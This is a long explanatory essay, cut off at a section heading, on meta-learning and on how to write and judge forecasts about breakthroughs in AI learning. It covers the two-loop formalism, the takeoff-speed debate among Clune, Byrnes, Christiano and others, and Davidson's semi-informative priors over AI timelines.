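# Forecasting breakthroughs in meta-learning, and how far confident predictions about AI can be trusted

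## What meta-learning is and what a forecast about it has to say

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is machine learning applied to learning itself. In ordinary machine learning, engineers choose a learning method by hand and use it to fit a model to one task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs. In meta-learning, they train a system across many tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts how the system learns so that it needs less data or fewer steps for the next task. The idea goes back to the 1980s and drew wider attention once large language models began to learn tasks from a handful of examples in a prompt.

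People can learn a new job, game or language without anyone redesigning their brains, and forecasters care about meta-learning because a machine that learned as flexibly might acquire most other abilities on its own. Some researchers therefore think a breakthrough in meta-learning could suddenly produce general capability, meaning the ability to do, or quickly learn to do, most intellectual tasks that people can do. Others expect a series of smaller steps. Both groups have made confident predictions, but these are hard to compare, partly because "meta-learning" refers to several different things and partly because many forecasters never state what would make their predictions correct.

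### The two loops

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is larger when the network's answers are worse. The standard method, gradient descent, finds the small change to the weights that would reduce the loss fastest, makes it, and repeats. Someone has to choose the starting weights, the size of each change and many other things before training begins. In *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) use ω for these choices, the "how to learn", and θ for the weights. Ordinary training searches for θ with ω fixed, while meta-learning searches for ω as well.

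The search runs in two loops. The inner loop takes one task and learns it by whatever method ω prescribes. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures how well each resulting model does on fresh examples, and changes ω to improve the average. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a collection of animal photographs that has only ten images of each kind of animal, too few to train an ordinary classifier. Cats against dogs is one task, cats against horses another. No single task supplies enough data, but all of them call for finding the animal in the picture and comparing ears, noses and outlines, and the outer loop can extract that common skill because it works across all the tasks. In symbols, the aim is to

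choose ω to minimise E[ L( θ(ω, A), B ) ].

Here A is a task's training examples, and B is other examples of the same task. θ(ω, A) is the set of weights the inner loop reaches when it learns from A by method ω, and L is the loss of those weights on B. E is the average over tasks drawn from some distribution, usually written p(T). Since B differs from A, a method that only memorises its training examples scores badly. To test ω, researchers freeze it, take tasks that the outer loop never used, let the inner loop learn each from a few examples, and measure the loss.

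### An example with a single weight

Let each task have one weight w, a right answer c, and the loss k(w − c)²/2, where k sets how steep the loss is. (There is no noise, so A and B give the same loss.) The gradient is k(w − c). A step of size a moves w to w − ak(w − c), which leaves an error of

(1 − ak)(w − c).

The learning method has one adjustable part, the step size, so ω is simply a.

Suppose that every training task has k = 1 and that the tasks differ only in c. A cautious engineer might pick a = 0.1, which removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step and takes 22 steps to remove nine tenths of the initial error. The outer loop tries other values, keeps those with lower losses, and arrives at a = 1, where 1 − ak is zero. From then on the system solves any such task in one step, even if its value of c never came up in training. Meta-learning is meant to produce large jumps like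 this one, though this example is very small.

If the same system is given a task with k = 3, the factor 1 − ak is −2, so each step doubles the error and flips its sign. After ten steps, the error is about a thousand times its original size. The engineer's smaller step size of 0.1 would eventually have brought the error close to zero. Nothing in training revealed this problem, because the learned rule worked perfectly on tasks with k = 1.

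One remedy is to broaden the training tasks. If half of them have k = 1 and half have k = 3, with the same spread of starting errors, the best single step size is 5/14, or about 0.36. One step then leaves 64% of the error when k = 1 and 7% when k = 3, so it reduces the error on both kinds of task but eliminates it on neither. Another remedy is to let the outer loop choose from a wider range of methods. A method that stores two successive gradients can calculate k from the difference between them and then move directly to c, for any k. But if every training task had k = 1, nothing in training would favor this method.

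Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, proves that if a set of candidate solutions contains good answers to enough training tasks, with enough examples of each, then it very probably contains good answers to new tasks from the same distribution. Halving the tolerated error at least quadruples the number of training tasks in the bound. The theorem doesn't cover tasks from other distributions, and Baxter adds that somebody must still guess which family of solutions to search. In practice, Hospedales and colleagues report that "meta-overfitting", in which what the outer loop learned on its training tasks fails on new ones, is fairly common, especially when there were few training tasks. Much of the dispute about sudden general capability is over whether anyone can make a training distribution broad enough to include most of what people learn, or find a learned method that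 works far outside its training distribution.

### What the word covers

The term "meta-learning" has been broad from the start. In his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) wanted a system to treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and he wanted more than one such level of improvement. He conceded that computers were then clearly too weak for the more ambitious version. A decade later, Thrun and Pratt (1998) wrote the overview for the collected volume *Learning to Learn*. Thrun's working definition was that a learner learns to learn if its performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen. That definition includes much that few people now call meta-learning, such as transfer learning, where engineers train a network on one task and then adapt it to another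 without an outer loop.

The term "meta-learning" now covers three things that a forecaster should keep separate. The first, learned starting points and update rules, is the closest to the formula above. The outer loop might find a step size, a loss function, starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough for any task in the family, or a small network that computes the weight changes in place of gradient descent. In each case the weights still change when the system learns something new.

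In-context learning leaves the weights fixed, and whatever the system learns from examples in its input is held in its temporary internal activity. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell built an early example in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001). They used gradient descent, whereas many earlier attempts had relied on evolutionary search, which becomes unmanageable for large networks. At each step, their network received two numbers and the correct answer for the previous pair, and had to predict the value of an unknown quadratic function. After the outer loop had gone through its training data 25,000 times, the weights were frozen, and the network could learn a new quadratic function from the same set in about 35 steps. They held that the choice of training data is what separates meta-learning from ordinary learning, because the data has to contain many functions instead of one.

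Language models show the same ability, although nobody set out to train them on quadratics or on any list of tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave in-context learning its current sense, as the inner loop of a process whose outer loop is training on a vast body of text. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several, all without any change to its weights. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes this as unsurprising, because predicting the next word, seeing the actual word and predicting again is already the prediction with feedback that meta-learning requires, and the internet supplies the variety of tasks.

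How much of this is learning remains unclear. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task afresh or recognises a pattern from its training. The two are hard to separate because, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out, a problem can be new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer one, as when the 2001 network was given a new quadratic function after training on others. *Learning without training* (2025), by Dherin, Munn and colleagues, takes the view that models do pick up patterns absent from training, and shows that reading a prompt can be mathematically equivalent to making a small temporary change to some of the weights. Hoppmann and Scholz still think it is difficult to tell how far the abilities of large models are genuine meta-learning, because there are no precise measures.

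A model loses what it learns in context when the context ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but form no new ones. The missing ability is continual learning, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines as learning a sequence of tasks, carrying knowledge forward, without getting worse at the earlier ones. That decline, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, can be steep. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), companies work around the problem by updating their models centrally every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation. Continual learning overlaps with meta-learning, because an outer loop could train a system to learn without forgetting, but most work on continual learning has no outer loop.

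Meta-learning also covers AI systems that do research on learning methods. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, count it as meta-learning when a language model writes a new learning algorithm as code, receives the test results and proposes another. This kind of search typically tries tens of algorithms, while blind evolutionary search tries thousands. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that also revise the procedure they use to make revisions, much as Schmidhuber had wanted. Here the outer loop does roughly the job of a human researcher. Unlike a well-chosen step size, a better outer loop of this kind could speed up work on everything else.

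### What a checkable forecast contains

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed to reach general AI by automating the search for network designs, learning algorithms and training environments. He judged this route "more likely" to get there first than building systems by hand, though with "high uncertainty". Nobody can score this forecast, because it has no date or number and the paper describes general AI only as roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Such forecasts are typical. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found that many were too vague to judge, and that the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find.

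A forecast that others can check includes an event, a date, a probability and a procedure for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, words its questions so that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes count. A forecast about meta-learning might read: "There is a 15% probability that by the end of 2029 an AI system, given ten hours with each of ten video games released after its training, will play at least eight of them as well as the average person given the same time, as reported by a named evaluator." People might object to the choice of games, but they would agree on what the 15% refers to.

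Such questions usually go wrong in their wording. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term. It also warns of trivial pathways, by which an event can occur without the development that the question was about. For example, if a forecaster in 2000 had asked when a neural network would learn a new task with no change to its weights, the quadratic network would have resolved the question within a year without bringing general capability any nearer. The video-game question has the same flaw if the developer may choose the games, because the developer could train the system on hundreds of near copies. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends fall-back criteria in case the source meant to resolve the question stops publishing.

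A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about one in five of the events given a 20% probability happen. One surprise does not refute a 10% forecast, because about one in ten such events should happen. Among ten independent events at 10% each, at least one will occur 65% of the time, three or more only 7% of the time, and five or more less than 0.2% of the time. Five or more would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the forecaster's calibration. A single surprise is still evidence, and it favors a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 10% by a factor of five.

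Measuring calibration takes many questions. Even a hundred are barely enough to distinguish events that happen 60% of the time from events that happen 70% of the time, because chance typically moves the observed frequency by about five percentage points. Breakthroughs in meta-learning will never supply that many questions, and the questions they do supply are not independent, since one discovery could resolve a dozen at once. We therefore have to judge the calibration of people who forecast these breakthroughs mostly by their forecasts of other, nearer events. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every question the long-run average is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones, so tournaments use scoring rules that also reward making that distinction.

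### Whether, when and with what effect

"There will be a breakthrough in meta-learning" is almost empty without a date, because it has unlimited time to come true. A forecast of when is best given as probabilities for different dates. A forecaster might put 10% on a breakthrough by the end of 2030, 50% on one by 2045, and 20% on its never coming. A journalist could truthfully report that she expects it in about two decades, or that she sees a one-in-ten chance of it within four years, though the two reports sound like opposing views.

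A forecast should give the effect of a breakthrough separately, as a conditional probability. Suppose two people each see a 5% chance that a breakthrough happens by 2035 and leads to general capability within a year. The first gives the breakthrough a 50% chance and, if it happens, a 10% chance of having that effect. The second gives the breakthrough a 10% chance and the effect 50%. The combined figure of 5% hides this difference, but when the breakthrough is announced, the first person should move to 10% and the second to 50%. If a year then passes without general capability, the first has little reason to reconsider, while the second should.

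McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues turned the idea into a method in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and collected 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about the risks of AI. They then asked how informative each answer would be about a distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI by 2100. A tree for meta-learning might begin with whether a deployed model that learns a skill from a user on Monday still has it in its weights on Friday. The next question might be whether such skills carry over to different kinds of work, and general capability would come after that.

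## Arguments over whether a better way of learning could bring general capability suddenly

People who expect a breakthrough in learning to bring general capability within months usually rely on some version of these four premises:

1. The parts of AI systems that people design by hand eventually give way to parts that machines learn.
2. The learning algorithm is one of those parts, and people still design most of it by hand.
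3. A system that learned much better than today's systems would acquire the other skills by itself.
4. The computers and data that such a system needs already exist.

If all four hold, whoever finds the better method can use it at once, without building new data centres, gathering new data or engineering the system's skills one by one. The only delay is the time the system takes to learn.

No one person has defended the whole list in this form. Clune makes the argument about learned parts. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture he gave at MIT in 2018, presented the learning algorithm as something a machine could learn, and was frank about how far the idea had got. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, holds that a general ability to learn and reason carries over from one field to the rest.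 Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, agrees with him there and adds that the computers are already in people's homes. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive to superhuman. Steven Byrnes studies how the brain learns, with AI safety in mind.)

### From learned features to learned learning

Clune's main evidence is the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand and failed. They then combined hand-written detectors for edges and textures with a machine that learned how to use them together. Since about 2012, networks have learned the whole task from the raw image, and they do it better and adapt more easily to new kinds of picture. The layout of the networks seemed to be going the same way. When Clune wrote, a network designed by automatic search held the record on ImageNet, an image-recognition test that human designers had worked on for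 years. He expects learning algorithms to follow, with abrupt results. He thinks hand-built systems will be more useful for a while, and then fully learned systems will overtake and "rapidly far exceed" them.

Clune also thinks the alternative, building general AI by hand from separate components, looks hopeless. Researchers have proposed dozens of components it might need, such as kinds of memory, planning methods and ways of exploring, and someone would have to pick the right version of each and make them work together. Forty components with only two versions each would give about a trillion combinations. The successful attempts he knew of had combined between six and thirteen components.

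The vision example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. People chose the layout and training rule of the networks that learned to see in 2012. Learning replaced human design at one level of the system, and the designers moved up to the next. People also designed most of the later improvements, including the transformer, the network layout behind today's language models. The history of vision is consistent with this trend continuing until nothing is left for people to design, but also with people keeping the top level for a long time.

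Clune's other argument is based on evolution rather than on a trend. Evolution is a simple process with no understanding of what it makes, and it produced the human mind, so an outer loop can produce a general learner. The argument doesn't establish how much computation that would take. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives estimates by two of his colleagues. Joseph Carlsmith's median figure for the brain is 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 operations over thirty years of life. Ajeya Cotra put the computation in all the nervous systems of evolutionary history at 10^41 operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25. A human lifetime of learning, the inner loop, would therefore take less computation than training GPT-4 did. Evolution's outer loop would take as much as about five thousand trillion such training runs. The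 premise that the computers already exist is thus plausible for running a finished learner, but far from true for repeating the blind search that produced the human one.

Clune knows this, and wants researchers to find out what made evolution work and imitate it "without requiring a planet-sized computer". Gradient descent certainly searches far better than random mutation, but each step of the outer loop still requires at least one whole course of learning, and the system often has to trace the effect of a change back through every step of that course. Clune says this limits how hard the tasks can be, how long they can last and how many improvements the outer loop can make.

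Experiments also take time, even when computing is cheap. Byrnes expects that training his hypothetical system from a random start to adult human level would take a couple of weeks. If each run depended on the result of the one before, a hundred runs would take nearly four years. This is a pessimistic case, because laboratories can run many experiments at once and try most ideas on small models first. But even a cleverer researcher, human or artificial, would have to wait for results.

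Sutskever worried most that meta-learning struggles with tasks unlike those in its training distribution, the same weakness that made the learned step size fail on steeper tasks. He called meta-learning a beautiful idea that "doesn't really work, but it kind of works", and compared this difficulty to leaving school for a job, where people can use only a fraction of what they learned and must learn much from scratch.

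Clune's answer is to have an algorithm invent the training tasks as well. He considers this the hardest of the three "pillars" of his programme, the others being better network layouts and better learning algorithms. A system from his group called POET pairs simulated walking robots with obstacle courses. When a robot can manage its course, POET makes an altered copy of the course. It keeps the copy if it is not too hard for at least one robot and not too easy for any, and pairs it with whichever robot does best on it. The courses get harder without anyone planning them, but they are still obstacle courses. As Clune says, the simulator cannot produce a door or a game of chess. He would like a generator that could produce any learning environment, but admits he doesn't know what to reward it for, so his approach still involves guesswork, now about how to generate tasks rather than which ones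 to train on.

Sutskever did argue for a sudden rise in capability in the same lecture, but he based the argument on self-play, not meta-learning. In self-play, copies of a system compete and so supply each other with opponents of the right strength. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had gone from random moves to beating the world champion at the one-against-one version in about five months. Sutskever said that if general intelligence emerges from a society of competing agents, and if progress there is as fast as it was in Dota, then competence should rise very quickly. He called this a "speculative digression". In another talk that year, he urged his audience to take near-term AGI seriously as a possibility, citing the previous six years of progress in deep learning generally.

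Byrnes expects human researchers to discover the better learning algorithm while playing with small models, much as they discovered the current ones, so his argument doesn't depend on the outer loop. Someone can therefore reject the first two premises, believe that machines will never design their own learning methods, and still expect a sudden jump in capability.

### Whether one learner could pick up everything else

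How much a better learner would change depends mostly on the claim that it would acquire other skills by itself. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do research and development to fit AI to each new job, such as industrial design. Byrnes contrasts this with the views of economists, who tend to assume that people will do that work, and of many AI researchers, who reply that AI systems will. The world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and those who want to do industrial design learn how. A person handed the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets better within hours, without an engineer preparing their brain beforehand.

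Byrnes thinks a fairly simple method could bring general capability because the brain's design has to fit into the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The same design then produced farming, computers and rockets, though none of these had helped our ancestors survive on the savannah. He regards the cortex, with its hundred million or so similar units, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated, and calls whatever it does the "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Yudkowsky has long used the same comparison with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky also puts great weight on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system that is good at AI research makes itself better at it. Byrnes considers this almost irrelevant, because a system able to do excellent AI research would already have the general learning ability in dispute.

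The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog they shared, disputes this whole account. He sees "intelligence" as a name for many separate abilities, each with its own methods and knowledge. In his view, progress comes from a large number of small improvements to these abilities, spread over many organisations that copy and buy from one another. A better way of learning would be one more improvement, possibly a large one, but the others would still be needed.

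The human example is less conclusive than Byrnes suggests. People with much the same brains as ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. They already had the learning algorithm, and a large part of what they lacked was surely the accumulated knowledge that Hanson stresses. Byrnes answers that software can catch up faster, because its developers can run a million copies at high speed and merge what they learn, so that a day spent reading about an unfamiliar subject is worth months or years of human study. Today's language models provide some support for both sides. One training method produced translation, programming and much else, which a strict version of Hanson's view would not predict, but it needed a large share of everything people have written.

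How much a better learning algorithm can learn also depends on the feedback it gets. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, an essay first written in 2016, reviews research on human experts, including a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. The essay lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions whose experts perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers among those whose experts do not. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out. A better algorithm can get more from each piece of feedback, but it can't learn from outcomes that nobody observes. The essay still concludes that AI systems might become dominant within days or weeks, since nobody has found a meaningful lower limit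 on the time required. The lack of a known limit leaves that possibility open but gives no reason to think it likely.

Some researchers think the missing ability is continual learning. In the discussion after his lecture, Sutskever said it seemed "patently wrong" that developers train a model and then freeze it, since the truly general part is the training process, which will learn from whatever data it is given. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards for its actions), now goes much further. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that a system able to learn on the job would need no separate training phase. In OaK, the design he proposed that year, every component learns all the time, and an outer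 process tunes a separate step size for every weight. He presents OaK as a research programme in which some parts don't work yet, including reliable continual learning in deep networks. It is a reason to expect a different kind of AI, but it offers little evidence about whether that kind would arrive suddenly.

These arguments are easier to judge once "learns much better" is defined. If it means "can learn anything a person can, as fast as a person can", then a much better learner would acquire the other skills by definition, and the only question is whether anyone will build one. If it means "needs a tenth as many examples on a set of standard tests", somebody could build one next year, and it might or might not acquire the other skills. Forecasters who switch from the second meaning to the first can end up predicting general capability from a modest laboratory result.

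### Whether a worse version would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, could grant all four premises and still deny that the change would be sudden. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" he argued that a slightly worse version of almost any useful thing is easier to build, so when many people want the thing, somebody builds the worse version first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* restates this as the claim that whoever can build something impressive this year could probably have built something a little less impressive last year. By this argument, companies should already be selling a machine that learns some jobs in a few months, at ten times the cost, before anyone builds one that learns any job in a week.

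Christiano's view can be tested. He expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. In a part of his essay that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, Christiano argued that slower takeoff means faster progress, because weaker AI systems would have transformed the economy before the strongest ones arrived. The two disagree mainly about the years before superintelligence. Yudkowsky cites historical cases in which the worse version of a technology made little difference.

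Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have made them years before, but he gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. In 2025 he responded to the suggestion that billions of dollars would already have uncovered a better learning algorithm. He replied that a million-dollar prize had not yet produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that a proof might look simple afterwards and still take very long to find. He expects language models to help researchers find the algorithm, but only as search engines and programming libraries already do.

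Byrnes's main reply to Christiano is that worse versions will exist and nobody will care. A new kind of learner has to compete with language models, which already do a great deal, so it will look like an academic curiosity until it can do something they can't. Byrnes thinks it will be almost finished by then. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence, meaning a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields, would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further work, done over at most two years. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned without human examples. Most of the work in building such a program goes into reaching the level of a skilled player, and it takes little more to get far above the best player. He can't think of an obstacle that would let the new method do impressive things but then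 hold it back from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he challenges his opponents to name one.

A critic who posted a long comment under Byrnes's post disputed his expectations about computing efficiency. Byrnes expects one gaming graphics card to be enough, with a thousand times less training computation than GPT-4. That is about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for a human lifetime given above. The critic thinks the first working versions would be far less efficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime. They expect developers to run these versions in the largest data centres and use them for AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers would also combine the new method with imitation of human text to get useful results sooner. The critic estimates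 that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation, or five to eight doublings, to go from skilled to far beyond human. A company with idle data centres might supply that increase in weeks, but one that had to build them would need years. The critic adds that the core of a modern language model would fit into a thirty-page guide but took many years of work to develop.

Evolution gives Christiano's side some further support. Each small change has to be useful or at least harmless when it appears, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that helped individually. But a design that developed gradually may not work when only partly copied. Engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder engines that all worked, whereas someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Early versions of the new algorithm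 may likewise be useless if researchers copy the brain, though they should be usable as products if researchers get there by improving existing methods.

Whether an advance looks sudden also depends on the trend it is compared with. A learner that went from nothing to human level in a year would be a huge leap over its predecessors. But if language models were already close to human level at most work, the best AI available to the public might barely improve that year. The stronger existing systems become, the less general capability a new one could suddenly add, even if Byrnes is right about everything else.

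Much of this can be tested. Historians of technology can check whether learned parts keep replacing designed ones. Laboratories can test whether a learned learning rule beats a human-designed one on unfamiliar tasks, and whether a system that gets better at learning one kind of thing also gets better at learning others. Christiano and Byrnes make opposite predictions about whether companies will spend several years selling mediocre versions of the new learner. The claim about computers is harder to test, because nobody can measure how much computing power a method needs until the method exists.

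Until such evidence comes in, a forecaster has to multiply the probabilities of the premises. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and also gives an 80% chance that no weaker but useful version comes first, should give a sudden jump by this route a 33% chance. Byrnes's route replaces the first two premises with another, that the core of intelligence is simple enough for people to find.

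### Why a breakthrough resists dating

These arguments don't establish when such a breakthrough would come. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason for this limit in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that people cannot predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and they cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre later used a Stone Age conversation to illustrate that predicting an idea in detail requires already having it. Someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, a listener asks what a wheel is, and the predictor invents it by explaining rims, spokes and axles.

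Forecasters cannot date the invention of a new learning algorithm the way an engineer dates the opening of a bridge, by listing the remaining jobs and adding up how long they take. Anyone who could describe the missing algorithm well enough to list the remaining steps would already have done most of the work of inventing it.

Popper's argument rules out predicting a breakthrough's date from the content of the idea behind it, but forecasters have other methods. Mathematicians can predict that somebody will one day settle the Riemann hypothesis without having the proof, because they can say exactly what a proof must achieve. A forecaster can likewise describe a breakthrough by what it does, as in the video-game question of the previous section, and then estimate how often problems of that sort get solved. If the breakthrough turns out to need more computing instead of a new idea, as it might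 on Clune's approach, its date depends partly on the price of chips, which has followed a fairly steady trend.

A breakthrough in learning could come from people who don't think they are working on learning, which makes it hard to know where to look. Clune remarks that nobody would have invented the microwave oven by rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster, because the technology came out of radar. If a breakthrough in learning came from another field in the same way, the rate of progress in meta-learning papers wouldn't tell us much about when to expect it.

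Without such shortcuts, Byrnes has little to base his own estimate on. He says "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody knows. He defends both ends of that range without relying on any knowledge of the algorithm. Against people who think 2030 is too soon, he points out that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning as a whole was a backwater until 2012. Against people who think 2050 is too late, he argues that simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time.

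### Counting the years without success

A forecaster who can't tell what the idea will be can still count how long people have looked for it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable tomorrow's sunrise is, given only that the sun has risen every day so far. Davidson asked the same kind of question about AGI, but with a run of failures instead of successes. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and he counts each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field of AI began, as one failed trial.

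Suppose every year has the same unknown chance p of success and, before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of N failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)^N over all those values, which is 1/(N + 1). For N + 1 failures it is 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (N + 1)/(N + 2) as the chance that year N + 1 fails when the first N have failed, so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(N + 2). Over the next m years, the chance of at least one success is

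m / (N + m + 1).

By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed without success. The chance of success is then 1/72 (1.4%) in the next year and 10/81 (about 12%) in the next ten years.

Davidson does not trust this figure, because of what the same rule would have implied in 1956: a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever go like that. A rule that starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after 70 failures. His remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, 1/F, which changes the formula to

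m / (N + m + F − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case F = 2. In effect, the forecaster pretends to have watched F − 1 failures and one success before the real trials began. To choose F, Davidson listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for having picked successes. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, and that a notable open mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. He found all these arguments weak and settled on F between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his best guess. After 70 years of failure, this gives a ten-year chance of 5.6% for F = 100, 2.6% for F = 300 and 0.9% for F = 1,000. With F = 300, the 299 imaginary failures count for about four times as much as the 70 real ones.

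Counting each year as one trial gives 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. One could instead count each year of one researcher's work as a trial. If the field grows by 11% a year, roughly the growth rate of its published papers when Davidson wrote, the total work ever done nearly triples in ten years. Most of the trials up to the end of that decade would then take place during it, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 65% for the decade instead of 12%.

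Davidson thinks this goes too far, because ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. He prefers to count each 1% increase in the total work done so far as one trial. A field that grows at a steady rate then has the same number of trials every year, and Laplace's rule gives 12% again. His own version gives a higher figure for AI. He sets the chance per trial so that the answer stays the same for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. AI research has grown faster, so it has about two and a half times as many trials a year. With F = 300, the ten-year figure rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

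Davidson also counted trials by computing power, treating each 1% increase in the largest training run as one trial. He started with the computing that one dollar would buy in 1956 and ended with GPT-3 in 2020. Over that time, computing became cheaper by a factor of 10^11 and spending on one run rose to $4.6 million, so the largest run grew by a factor of nearly 10^18. He expected computing to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest run then cost $100 million, growth from 2020 to 2036 would account for 3.3 of the 21 factors of ten since 1956, and Laplace's rule would give a 16% chance of AGI in that period. If it cost $100 billion, that growth would account for 6.3 of 24, and the chance would be 26%.

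Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036, as he saw it from the end of 2020, were these:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the count in about 2000, when, by some estimates, computers as powerful as the brain first became affordable, so the earlier failures hardly matter. He weighted the methods by judgement, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For 2036, he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

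The same calculation for a breakthrough in meta-learning gives different results depending on what counts as a breakthrough, even though the history is the same. If the search began with Schmidhuber's thesis in 1987 and has never succeeded, 39 years have passed without a success, and Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of one in the next ten. But someone could fairly say that the search succeeded in 2020, when GPT-3 learned tasks from examples in its prompt. With one success in 39 years, the chance of another in the next ten is 36%.

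Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Davidson's framework. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability is evidence about later trials. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of coin tosses, but replies that his results depend more on the inputs than on this assumption. He also tried models in which several steps must be completed in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but later came within a factor of two of his simpler model, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for there being only one. He tested only a few such models and doesn't consider the question settled.

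The method is more useful for judging other people's confidence than for producing a forecast. Seventy years of failure do not by themselves justify near-certainty that the next ten will fail too, since Laplace's rule still gives a 12% chance of success. Davidson found that a figure below about 5% for 2036 had to come mainly from the starting assumption, which would be a belief in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The method cannot justify near-certainty that AGI will come soon either, because it spreads its probability over a very long period and cannot single out one decade as the likely one. People who are 95% sure either way must be relying on something other than the count. Between those extremes, the count does little to narrow the forecast, because forecasters can reasonably disagree about the starting date, the unit and F.

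They may well have other evidence, since the framework ignores how close existing systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. AI has advanced so much since that it may now make the figures too low.

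## Experiments with systems trained to learn

Laboratory experiments provide some of the evidence that a count of years leaves out. They show what an outer loop finds and how far outside its training distribution the result still works, which was Sutskever's main worry in 2018.

Most of the systems in experiments from before 2025 were tiny compared with the models of 2026, and their scores don't measure what AI can do today. Most of these experiments are still useful because the researchers knew every task the outer loop had used, so they could tell exactly what was new to the system. That is almost impossible with a model trained on much of the internet.

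### Learning where to start

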